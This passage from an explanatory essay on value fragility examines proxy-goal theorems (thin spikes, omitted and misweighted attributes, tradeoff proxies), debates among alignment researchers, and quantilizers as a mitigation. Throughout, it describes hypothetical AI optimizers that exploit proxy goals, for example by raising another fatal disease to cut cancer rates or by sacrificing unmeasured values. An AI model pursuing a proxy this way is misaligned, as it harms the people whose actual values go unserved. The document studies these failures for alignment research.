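3. Add a downward spike somewhere else, say at position 0.5, so that g also reaches 0. It covers 0.003 on each side.

The two spikes cover 0.9% of the dial, so the goal passes. Its only peak is at position 0, so a maximizer turns the dial all the way down. For any smaller β, someone could build a passing goal with thinner spikes.

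A weak optimizer might not reveal the problem. Under the optimization rule in the first section, with all positions equally likely at the start, the spike is so narrow that it receives only about 1% of the probability at an optimizing power of k = 50, and the expected human value is about 0.95. The spike receives about half of the probability at k = 160 and nearly all of it at k = 300.

Theorem 5.1 shows that the existential reading is true under this measure for any positive amount of permitted error. It doesn't support the almost-all reading. Cross and colleagues describe the goal in their proof as "not particularly natural", and they expect that the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity under a strong proxy condition. They don't define "natural" or prove this, so their expectation is best treated as an informed guess, although it comes from people whose work others might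 cite as evidence that values are fragile.

### What would rule out the spike

A guarantee that f and g differ by at most a small amount at every state would rule it out, by the 2e bound. Cross and her co-workers acknowledge this in an informal account of the work, but they doubt that anyone could obtain such a guarantee. The largest gap between f and g depends on the whole space, and a change at one tiny spot can alter it drastically. They suspect that every condition strong enough to give useful guarantees would have the same problem.

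Some arithmetic supports their doubt, at least if the researchers rely on random testing, which can show that errors are rare but gives little information about how bad the rarest ones are. Suppose they compare f and g at 10,000 random states of the railway with 20 switches and find no disagreement. They can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 0.03%. The agent could still rate roughly 300 states wrongly, and the gap at any of them could be as large as 1.

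Testers could do better if they knew where to look. The spike proof assumes that the sampling distribution spreads its probability smoothly, so that a small enough region gets almost none of it. If there is a single worst state and testers always check it, no goal that peaks there will pass. But Cross and colleagues point out that this doesn't help much, because a goal could peak right next to the worst state and produce something almost as bad. Testers would also have to know which state was worst.

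Another way to exclude thin spikes is to limit how steeply ratings can change. Suppose neither f nor g can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. A catastrophic goal has a state where g is 1 and f is 0. The difference between them can shrink by at most 10 per unit, so it stays above 0.1 for a distance of at least 0.09. On the dial, such a goal would disagree with f over at least 9% of positions, and a test with β at 0.01 would catch it. This protection disappears quickly as describing a state takes more numbers. If a state consisted of ten numbers instead of one, a ball with a radius of 0.09 would fill less than a billionth of the space.

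Steepness limits also appear in work on reward functions, which score the steps an AI agent takes. Researchers want a distance between reward functions that predicts regret, the value an agent loses by doing what is best for the wrong one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC and proves that regret tends to 0 as the distance does. The proof covers finite worlds and extends to continuous ones if the rewards can't change too steeply. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the argument to a newer distance, SRRD, and obtains a similar bound under an assumption about how the states are sampled.

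These results are consistent with the claim that tiny departures can be catastrophic. In any fixed finite world, a small enough average error forces the error at every state to be small, and the 2e bound then applies. But the average may have to be tiny. The catastrophic railway goal has an average gap of 0.25, because it is wrong by 1 at one state in four. With 20 switches, the same kind of goal has an average gap of less than one millionth. So even if regret provably vanishes in the limit, a goal could still be disastrous at any distance that engineers could realistically achieve.

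How situations are sampled matters as much as the formula. A test that weighted situations by how often they arose before the snake reward would have found almost no disagreement between "fewer snakes" and "more dead snakes", because hardly anyone had a reason to farm snakes. The reward then made snake farming common. An AI agent optimizing for a proxy can also make rare situations common, so a low disagreement rate on ordinary situations may be weak evidence about the ones the agent creates.

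### Closeness in description

People also call two goals close if a small edit turns the description of one into the description of the other. Adding the minus sign mentioned in the first section is one of the smallest possible edits, and it turns f into −f, so the existential reading is true under this measure.

The reversed goal is not close to human values in the other senses. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the railway ratings gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The agent rates every state differently from the humans, and the largest gap is 1, the maximum possible. Even a quick test of the agent's behaviour would probably expose the error.

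| Railway goal | Ratings, from straight to crash | Disagreement rate | Largest gap | Edit to the description | What humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the crash | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 | 25% | 1.0 | Change one number | 0.0 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | Add a minus sign and a constant | 0.0 |
| Slightly generous | 0.95, 0.75, 0.45, 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | Add a constant | 0.9 |
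| Confuses the top two | 0.79, 0.81, 0.4, 0.0 | 50% | 0.11 | Change two numbers | 0.7 |

The slightly generous goal is harmless because it ranks the states exactly as humans do, but it has the highest possible disagreement rate with f. The goal that overrates the crash has the lowest disagreement rate of the four. Measuring closeness by the length of the edit doesn't separate harmless edits from disastrous ones either, because adding a constant and adding a minus sign are both very short edits.

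An edit's effect on the goal also depends on which part of the description it changes. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, one of which gives the sign. If a goal contains a weight stored this way, flipping the sign bit reverses the weight, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in eight million. Flipping any of the last 20 bits changes it by no more than about 6%, so most single-bit errors in that weight would be mild. So even if one accepts this measure of closeness, the sign flip shows only that a bad small edit exists.

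The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, so an edit that is short in one language may be long in another. This is a serious problem when people use description length to decide how likely each goal is, as they do with simplicity priors.

Someone who already has a description of f can describe the spike goal briefly as "the same as f, except that the worst state gets the highest rating". So we can't dismiss the goal as too complicated just because it needs an exception at one precise place. We also can't infer from the short description or the thinness of the spike whether a training process would ever add that exception.

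### Wentworth and Turner on what to specify

Wentworth made the choice of distance measure central to the debate when he objected, in reply to Grace's 2019 piece, that nobody knows which measure is relevant. A neural network's internal representation may place goals far apart that seem close to a person, or place goals close together even though the difference between them is disastrous for people. He added that many mathematically simple distance measures make value fragile. The theorems above support this claim for the disagreement rate, but they show only that disastrous near misses exist.

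Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning distances. Simple mathematical rules for recognizing images or speech would be fragile too, but trained systems handle both tasks well. Wentworth answered that a system can learn a distance that is useful for prediction without learning the human one. He accepted that a vision model with richer training data would learn roughly what people mean by a tree. He didn't expect the same for values, partly because people disagree about values in a way they don't about trees, and partly because a system could predict the world well without treating anything in it as having values.

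Near the end of that conversation, it became clear that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, so the share of bad near misses mattered to him, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee that somebody could check in advance. A single undetected disaster would break that guarantee. They could have agreed on every fact about near misses and still disagreed about whether to worry.

About a year later, Turner reviewed Grace's piece and the discussion under it. He thought people were talking past one another because they hadn't noticed that fragility is a measure of sensitivity. To measure it, one takes a starting point and some dynamics (the process that leads from an agent's goals to an outcome), changes the starting point in specified ways, which Turner calls perturbations, and sees how much the human value of the outcome changes. On this view, "is value fragile?" has no answer until someone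 specifies both the perturbations and the dynamics. Changing the finished goal of a maximizer is one kind of perturbation, and changing the training of an agent that is still learning human values is another. Two people could agree on how close a goal is to human values and still disagree about fragility, if one expects a single powerful maximizer and the other expects a slow transition with many partly aligned systems.

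Wentworth replied that leaving out the dynamics was the appeal. If fragility depends only on a distance, researchers can study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. They would ask "under which distances is value fragile?" and then work out which distance applies in each scenario. If an AI rapidly improved itself, this might be the AI's own sense of which things are similar. If companies ran many competing AI systems, outcomes with similar economic results might count as close.

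Turner wondered whether this removed the dynamics, since something has to produce the perturbations. Wentworth said that once the perturbations are known, it doesn't matter what produced them. To make this precise, he proposed replacing a utility function u with a perturbed version u′ and asking when the world states that maximize u′ are also nearly optimal under u. He would reintroduce the dynamics as constraints on which world states the agent can reach.

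The railway example shows that these constraints can matter as much as the distance. If the agent whose goal overrates the crash controls only train 2's switch, and train 1 always goes straight, the agent can reach only two states. It rates them 0.9 and 0.7, so it sends both trains straight. The goal is exactly as close to human values as before, but it no longer causes a disaster. To that extent, Turner seems right to insist on the dynamics, and Wentworth's formulation can accommodate this point.

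Turner agreed that the formulation was basically what he had in mind. He called it a possible start for a research agenda on value fragility, although he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find. Wentworth then sketched a toy model of the kind of criterion he wanted. Near the best state, human value falls off roughly like an upside-down bowl, steeply in some directions and gently in others. Suppose moving a small distance d reduces value by about ½·c·d², where c is the curvature in that direction. When d is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 if c = 100 but only 0.00005 if c = 0.01. Value is then fragile to perturbations that shift the agent's favourite state in a steep direction, unless the constraints prevent that shift.

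Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems. One is that it describes f only near the best state, so it can represent a small shift in the favourite state but not a jump to the far end of the dial, which is what happens with the spike. The exchange ended without either of them endorsing a distance. The theorems of Cross and colleagues have the form the two were looking for, in which the perturbations come from the proxy condition and the dynamics from unlimited optimization.

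## Separating omitted values from misweighted ones

The railway and dial examples rate whole states of the world without specifying what makes a state good. Yudkowsky's examples concern the separate things people value. Each of his imagined minds lacks one of these, such as the dislike of endless repetition, and keeps the rest. An agent could also value all of them but give some too much or too little weight. The difference matters because researchers have proved a universal result about goals that leave something out, and it doesn't extend to goals that only get the weights wrong.

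### Values that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe each state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. They make the following assumptions:

- Human value rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- A cost function limits which combinations are possible. Every attribute uses up resources, so once the resources run out, the world can have more of one attribute only if it has less of another.
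- Each attribute has a lower bound, a level below which it can't fall.
- The agent's goal leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each attribute that it includes.
- The agent keeps changing the world until its goal is as high as it can go.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) calls a goal a subset proxy if it depends on only a subset of what people value.

The example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Human value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. Human value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting level. It also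 ends below its starting level for every other pair the designers might have chosen.

The final loss is moderate, though. The best possible state has 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. The system ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, 29% below the best.

Diversity and well-being fall to zero because, if any of either remained, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase revenue, and score higher on its own goal. More generally, Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such a state isn't necessarily bad, and could even be the best one available.

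### A universal theorem about omissions

The value of the final state depends partly on how low the omitted attributes can go. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Human value is x + y, and the world can reach any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has 3.32 units of each, for a value of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone pushes beauty to its lower bound. Neth sets that bound at 0, and the table adds two lower bounds.

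| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness the agent reaches | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the agent gives up 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. It makes this trade because its goal doesn't count beauty at all.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which losses can grow like this. Take any level of human value, u, and collect all the states that the cost function permits and that people value at u or more, ignoring the lower bounds for the moment. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it must become either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can produce this, for instance when each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the one before, and eventually almost none.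 If the condition holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the following:

For every proxy that includes only some of the attributes humans value, and every level u of human value, there is a bound B such that if an omitted attribute can fall below B, pursuing the proxy eventually brings human value down to u or lower.

This claim covers every proxy goal that includes only some of the things we value, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over goals. It holds even when the omitted value is minor, and regardless of the route the agent takes.

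But B can depend on the proxy and on u, so the theorem doesn't imply that every subset proxy leads to disaster in a particular world, where the lower bounds are already fixed. The theorem also doesn't measure how close a proxy is to the true goal. A goal that omits one attribute out of a thousand and a goal that omits 999 are both subset proxies, and either may weight the remaining attributes in ways that nobody would endorse.

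The harm comes from diverting resources away from omitted attributes, so an omission does no damage if the agent can't do this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level and whose goal otherwise matches human values. Any gain by this agent's measure is an equal gain in human value. They acknowledge that such an agent would be hard to build, because it would have to protect many attributes that its designers may not have identified.

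### Which omissions do harm

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that Theorem 2 explains when proxies do harm. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Theorem 2's condition. If the world starts with 2 units of each, an agent that maximizes happiness alone raises human value from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the same agent lowers human value from 6 to 4.25. Theorem 2 doesn't distinguish these cases, since it only establishes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough.

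He also objects that the condition excludes every human value function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than 0, then the states worth at least 0 include everything the cost function permits. That set isn't compact, because the cost function alone would let an attribute fall without limit. So a value function that runs from 0 to 1, like the ones in the railway and dial examples, can't satisfy the condition. But an agent can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

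Subset proxies are only one kind of faulty goal. Neth points out that someone who doesn't know how much two things matter might count them equally when one matters more. Someone might also track a thing they don't value because it usually accompanies something they do value, as the British officials did when they counted dead snakes. Theorem 1 extends to some of these correlated proxies, because its proof doesn't require people to value what the goal includes. It doesn't extend to a goal that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly, because that goal omits none.

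Even among subset proxies, some omissions do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, and human value is x + 2y. A unit of y uses as much of that limit as a unit of x but is worth twice as much to people, so the best plan is to set y to 5 and x to 0. An agent whose goal leaves out x does the same, so people lose nothing even though they value x.

To identify the harmful omissions, Neth proposes two conditions:

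- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every possible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present.

By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in the final state. That state is therefore worse than the best one if Minimal Balance holds, and worse than leaving the world alone if Actual Balance holds. Neth illustrates this with a university department that tries to maximize its number of publications. It might be worth making each paper slightly less significant to get many more papers, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

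These conditions are better tests of whether an omission does harm, because they use the world's real lower bounds and allow human value to have a floor. But they don't determine the size of the loss, so they don't establish that the agent loses almost everything. Neth counts it as an advantage that both conditions still hold when the scale of human value changes, as long as the order of states stays the same. The proportion of value lost can change with the scale. In the happiness and beauty example, the agent that ignores beauty loses 36% of the best possible value. Neth also considers the value function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the same choice loses about 1%.

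### Including everything at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues study the goals that Theorem 2 leaves out. They suppose that training has made the agent care about every attribute that people care about. The agent's goal, which they call a tradeoff proxy, rises with each attribute but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. For example, human value might be 2a + b while the agent's goal is a + 2b.

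How much people lose from this error depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a + b can be at most 1, the agent puts everything into b, and people get 1 instead of a possible 2. If a² + b² can be at most 1 instead, the agent chooses a mixture that gives people 80% of the best possible value.

Finding the worst that a tradeoff proxy can do requires knowing the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. A maximizer with a tradeoff proxy always ends up there, because anywhere else it could better achieve its goal by raising one attribute without lowering the others.

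Theorem 6.1 covers worlds where every attribute stays within fixed limits. Let η be a level of human value that would count as a serious loss. A tradeoff proxy is partially catastrophic if pursuing it without limit brings human value down to η or lower. Such a proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. This condition is necessary because the agent has to end up somewhere on the frontier. To show that it is also sufficient, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and build a goal that rises with every attribute but ranks that point above all other possible states.

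Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the frontier is a curve that runs from a few excellent meals to a great many bad ones. At the far end, the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody. A tradeoff proxy can rank that point highest even if it always scores more satisfaction higher when the number of meals stays the same, because it puts too little weight on satisfaction relative to meals at every point on the curve.

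Theorem 6.1 is an existence result, like the results about disagreement rates and thin spikes. It gives the lowest value that some tradeoff proxy could produce, but not the share of tradeoff proxies that come near it. The definition of a tradeoff proxy also places no limit on how wrong the rates can be. A goal that would sacrifice the satisfaction of a thousand customers for one extra meal is a tradeoff proxy, although few people would call it close to what the owner wants. A claim about near misses would have to limit the errors in the rates, and it is possible that no goal within that limit would choose the bad end of the curve.

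A tradeoff proxy is less likely to be catastrophic in the strict sense, because that would require the worst possible state to lie on the frontier. In the restaurant example, the worst state has no meals and no satisfaction, and every tradeoff proxy ranks serving bad meals above it. Cross and colleagues find that total catastrophe requires an unusual set of possible states, which they call "not terribly natural". They take the same view of "sturdy" worlds, in which no tradeoff proxy is even partially catastrophic. The simplest sturdy world is one where the attributes don't compete, so a single state is best for all of them and maximizes every tradeoff proxy.

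### Ten goods on one budget

A calculation shows how differently omissions and wrong weights can behave. Suppose that ten goods share a budget of 1, that none of them can fall below 0, and that all ten matter equally to people. The best plan is to spend 0.1 on each. The goods could combine in at least two ways:

- **Additive value:** f is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts. Each good contributes something by itself.
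- **Multiplicative value:** f is the product of the tenth roots of the ten amounts. If any good is at zero, the total is zero.

An agent that leaves out one good spends 1/9 on each of the others. Additive value falls from about 3.16 to 3, a loss of about 5%, while multiplicative value falls to zero.

Now suppose the agent includes all ten goods but halves the weight of one, from 0.1 to 0.05, and shares the remaining 0.95 equally among the other nine. If its goal is a product with these weights as exponents, it spends a share of the budget on each good equal to that good's weight, so the underweighted good gets 0.05 and each of the others gets about 0.1056. Human value is then 0.05^0.1 × 0.1056^0.9, or about 0.098, which is about 2% below the best possible value of 0.1. A similar agent with an additive goal loses about 1%.

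The table gives the losses for a wider range of errors. In every row except the last, the agent combines the goods by the same rule people use.

| The agent's error | Loss if value is additive | Loss if value is multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the weight of one good | 1% | 2% |
| Gives five goods twice the weight of the other five | 5% | 6% |
| Cuts the weight of one good to a tenth | 4% | 13% |
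| Leaves out one good | 5% | 100% |
| Leaves out five goods | 29% | 100% |
| Adds up the plain amounts, with a slight preference for one good | 68% | 100% |

The two rules give similar results when the agent halves a weight, but completely different results when it leaves a good out. Knowing only that an omission loses everything under the multiplicative rule, a reader would have no reason to expect that halving a weight loses just 2%. Under that rule, even a very small weight does much less damage than an omission, because any good with a positive weight gets a share of the budget, and value depends on the tenth root of that share, which is much larger than the share itself. To lose 95% of the value by underweighting one good, the agent would need to give it a weight below about 4 × 10^−15, which is some 26 trillion times too small.

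Omitting a good also won't eliminate all value if that good can't fall to zero. If something outside the agent's control kept it at 0.01, omitting it would reduce value by 13%, the same loss as cutting its weight to a tenth.

The last row shows that a goal can include everything at roughly the right weights and still be unsafe. This agent counts all ten goods almost equally, but its rule for combining them ignores diminishing returns, so it spends the whole budget on the good it slightly prefers.

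The frontier in this world consists of every way of spending the whole budget, and its worst points put everything into a single good. If value is additive, such a point still delivers 32% of the best possible value, so by Theorem 6.1 no tradeoff proxy can be sure to bring people below that. If value is multiplicative, the frontier contains points worth nothing. (Strictly, the multiplicative rule breaks an assumption of both theorems, because once one good is at zero, more of the others adds nothing.)

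### From omissions to other errors

Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because they remove things that seem to multiply the value of everything else, whereas a fondness for spicy food seems more like something that just adds some value of its own. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and writes that losing just one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". He also writes that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, people might even want to be its friends. This suggests he considered many other human qualities less essential, although people could want to befriend a species without trusting it with the future.

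Anyone who accepts these judgements should conclude that some omissions are fatal. They would need a separate argument to conclude anything about wrong weights, and under some conditions small errors in the weights can't be fatal. Suppose that human value is a weighted sum of terms, that no term is ever negative, and that the agent uses the same terms with every weight correct to within a factor of r. If x_f and x_g are again the states that humans and the agent rank highest, then:

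> f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g)/r ≥ g(x_f)/r ≥ f(x_f)/r²

If every weight is within 10% of the correct one, so that r is 1.1, people keep at least 82% of the best possible value, whatever combinations are possible. For them to lose 95%, at least one weight would have to be wrong by a factor of about 4.5.

This guarantee fails if some terms can be negative. Suppose that human value is happiness minus suffering, and that an agent must choose between a quiet world with 10 units of happiness and no suffering, and a crowded world with 100 units of each. The quiet world is worth 10 and the crowded one is worth 0. An agent that counts each unit of suffering as 0.89 instead of 1 scores the quiet world at 10 and the crowded one at 11, so it chooses the crowded world. An 11% error in one weight therefore loses all the available value. If the agent had overweighted suffering by 11% instead, it would have chosen correctly.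 The existential reading can therefore be true of small errors in weights as well as omissions.

Yudkowsky once described a wrong weight instead of an omission, in his 2013 example of aliens who are less easily bored and might replay one peak experience. In the multiplicative model, agents that gave novelty a tenth of its proper weight would still spend a tenth of the proper amount on it, and people would lose 13%. The aliens would give up novelty altogether only if they combined their values by a different rule, such as the one in the last row of the table, and being less easily bored doesn't determine which rule they use.

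## Setting how much loss counts and how hard the goal is pursued

Two people can agree about what humans value, which goals are near misses and how likely each near miss is, and still disagree about what share of them are bad. They may disagree about how much loss makes a near miss bad, or about how hard and how long the agent will pursue its goal.

The six errors in the example of ten goods on one budget show how much the loss threshold can matter. The table shows how many of them are bad at each of four thresholds.

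| A near miss is bad if it loses at least | Additive value | Multiplicative value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 50% | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 10% | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 5% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

We can't estimate the share of bad errors in any real case from six hand-picked ones. But if value is additive, most of these six are bad when a 5% loss counts as bad, and none are when only a near-total loss counts.

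### Partial catastrophe

Cross and colleagues build the threshold into a definition. Choose a level of human value, η, that is at least the lowest value f can take but below the highest. The agent's goal g is partially catastrophic, or η-catastrophic, if the following holds for every starting distribution p and every optimizer Ω:

> lim sup (as k → ∞) of E[f(x)] ≤ η, where x is drawn from Ω_k(g, p)

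In words, as optimizing power k grows without limit, expected human value ends up no higher than η. The exponential rule in the first section is one example of an optimizer. Another moves directly to a single favourite state as soon as k is above zero.

If η is the lowest possible human value, this is the definition of a catastrophic goal. Raising η can only add to the goals that qualify.

The words "every optimizer" make the definition strict. Suppose an agent ranks 100 states equally at the top, and humans rate 99 of them at 0 and the other at 1. An agent that picked one at random would leave humans with 0.01 on average, but the goal isn't η-catastrophic for any η below 1, because some optimizer picks the one good state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that some goals can be harmful under some optimizers and beneficial under others, and that their definition excludes such goals.

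It also excludes goals that do their damage only at moderate power. Suppose a world has a million equally likely states:

- Humans and the agent both rate one state at 1.
- The agent rates 100,000 states at 0.9, but humans rate them at 0.
- The agent rates the remaining states at 0.2, and humans rate them at 0.6.

Under the exponential rule, expected human value is 0.54 at k = 0, about 0.005 at k = 10 and below 0.002 at k = 50. It then recovers to about a half at k = 115 and almost 1 at k = 200. With unlimited power this agent produces the best possible world, so its goal doesn't count as even partially catastrophic, but an agent with the same goal and middling power would lose nearly all value.

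A strict criterion is useful in an existence theorem, but it misses some harmful goals when used to estimate the share of goals that are harmful. A better way to estimate that share would be to specify one optimizer and one level of power, then count the goals that bring expected human value down to η.

### Losing nearly everything or missing the best

In her 2019 piece, Grace questioned whether a slightly misaligned future would be bad at all. Even if an AI's somewhat wrong values became permanent, she thought, people might still recognize the result as a wondrous utopia, just not the very best one they could have designed with thousands of years of thought. One reader replied that our own world, with its plentiful food and clean water, would look like a wondrous utopia to our ancestors, yet we still want to do better. That is true, but wanting a better world doesn't make ours worthless.

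*No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought) gives a reason to take the shortfall seriously. It measures the value of a future by comparing gambles. Extinction scores 0, and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is "near-best".

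They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war and with little suffering, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Their shorter summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username), compares a guarantee of this future with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that intuition strongly favours the guarantee but think the intuition is wrong.

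Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw could remove most of a future's value, even if its inhabitants never noticed it. For example, people might treat conscious digital beings as property. Or they might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a terrible waste if those things matter in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of friendship and knowledge might be the wasteful one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

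They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034.

In this model, whether almost all futures fail also depends on how much loss counts as failure. If 0.48 stands for the value of the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that, so almost all fail to be mostly great. But only about 68% lose 95% or more of that value, so the "almost all" claim is false at that threshold.

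These futures are random, though, rather than produced by an agent with a near-miss goal. If such an agent gets every factor to between 0.9 and 1, the product of five factors averages 0.77 and can't fall below 0.59. With 100 factors, the product averages about 0.006, and practically every such near miss loses more than 95% of the value. So under the product model, the almost-all reading holds when value has many such factors, but not when it has few.

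In the discussion under the summary, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if value depends on many multiplied factors, people who improve some of them will still get others wrong and end up with very little. He concluded that efforts to improve the future matter more in worlds where value is less fragile. MacAskill replied that this would be right for 100 factors but maybe not for five. Shulman's objection is about where effort does the most good, so it doesn't show that value is robust.

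The assumption that the factors are independent is also questionable, since a civilization or an AI that is careful about one moral question may well be careful about the others. MacAskill and finm note in the same discussion that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise expected value without improving the average of any one factor. For example, if all five always took the same value, the expected product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

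The model may also be too optimistic, because a product of positive factors can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the essay's series, calls this a major mistake. People could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively, and the result might be worse than an empty universe.

### Value functions that make the target narrow

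In their other argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill survey the forms a value function can take. They call a function "fussy" if it gives high scores only to a narrow range of futures, and "easygoing" if it gives them to many. They argue that most plausible value functions are fussy.

| Form of the value function | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the resources used well | Fussy | A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would get about one 20-billionth of the possible value |
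| Value has a ceiling for the universe as a whole | Fussy | Humanity's contribution is so small beside the total that value still grows roughly in proportion to resources |
| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, and good and bad things count separately | Fussy | A tiny proportion of bad things can cancel half of the value |
| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, and people subtract the bad from the good first | Easygoing | A large surplus of good things reaches the ceiling despite many bad ones |

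The first form sets a high bar for how people use resources as well as how many they use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than ordinary ones, so a universe full of ordinary happy lives could still miss most of the possible value.

A numerical example shows how the last two forms differ. Let one unit be the amount of good in one star system's common-sense utopia, and suppose that x units of good are worth x/(x + 1), so one unit is worth 0.5 and the upper limit is 1. Now imagine a civilization with 10^22 units of good and one unit of bad, equal in size to a unit of good. If we score the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1, and subtracting 0.5 for the bad gives a total of about 0.5. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the total is almost 1.

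Subtracting first has a strange consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. A reader called OscarD suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of the population that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill agreed that this would work and said that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he added that the approach has other problems and would probably make near-term extinction look very desirable.

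A claim about what share of near misses lose nearly everything can depend on unresolved questions in ethics. In one illustrative comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a value function with no ceiling and 0.8 on functions with one. An agent whose near-miss goal reliably led to that utopia would therefore lose 99.99% of the achievable value on the function with no ceiling and 20% on the others. People who aren't sure which function is right could average the scores, but the result depends on how they compare the stakes across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods give more weight to views without a ceiling.

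A future that scores only 0.0001 as a fraction of the best future need not be worthless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that this kind of scoring can make a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best seem barren, when it might be wildly better than today's world. So Grace could be right that a slightly misaligned future would be wondrous, even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that it would miss nearly all achievable value. But such a future wouldn't fit Yudkowsky's 2009 description of one that contains almost nothing of worth.

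Their essay is also weaker evidence about near-miss goals than its title might suggest. They judge whether a view is fussy by considering futures in which people make no more serious effort than they do now to bring about the best outcome, whereas an agent with a near-miss goal would make an enormous effort to bring about something close to that outcome. They also say that hitting a narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely, since future people might converge on the right values or reach good compromises.

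### Choosing from the top thousandth

An agent doesn't have to choose the option that its goal ranks highest. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It works like this:

1. Start with a base distribution over the agent's options. This might weight each option by how likely a human would be to choose it.
2. Rank the options by how well they serve the agent's goal.
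3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

MIRI gives the example of an AI that is supposed to reduce cancer. A maximizer might do this by increasing some other fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A human would be very unlikely to choose that plan, so it has a low base probability, and a quantilizer will probably pick something else.

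The same reasoning applies to the thin spike, where a tiny group of terrible options scores highest on a near-miss goal. Suppose the spike covers one millionth of the options and q is one thousandth. The whole spike is in the top thousandth, so a random pick from that group has a 0.000001 / 0.001, or 0.1%, chance of landing in the spike, whereas a maximizer is certain to land there.

| q | Chance of hitting the spike |
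|---|---|
| 1 (no selection at all) | 0.0001% |
| One tenth | 0.001% |
| One thousandth | 0.1% |
| One hundred-thousandth | 10% |
| One millionth or less | 100% |

A quantilizer gives this protection because it can multiply the probability of any option by at most 1/q. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, which is ten times when q is 10% and a hundred times when q is 1%. This bound holds for every goal the agent might have, including the worst near miss, so nobody needs to know how likely that goal is. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives a plain-language account of Taylor's theorem, which states that nothing can beat a quantilizer for a given limit on worst-case expected cost if people know only the base distribution's expected cost and nothing else about the true costs.

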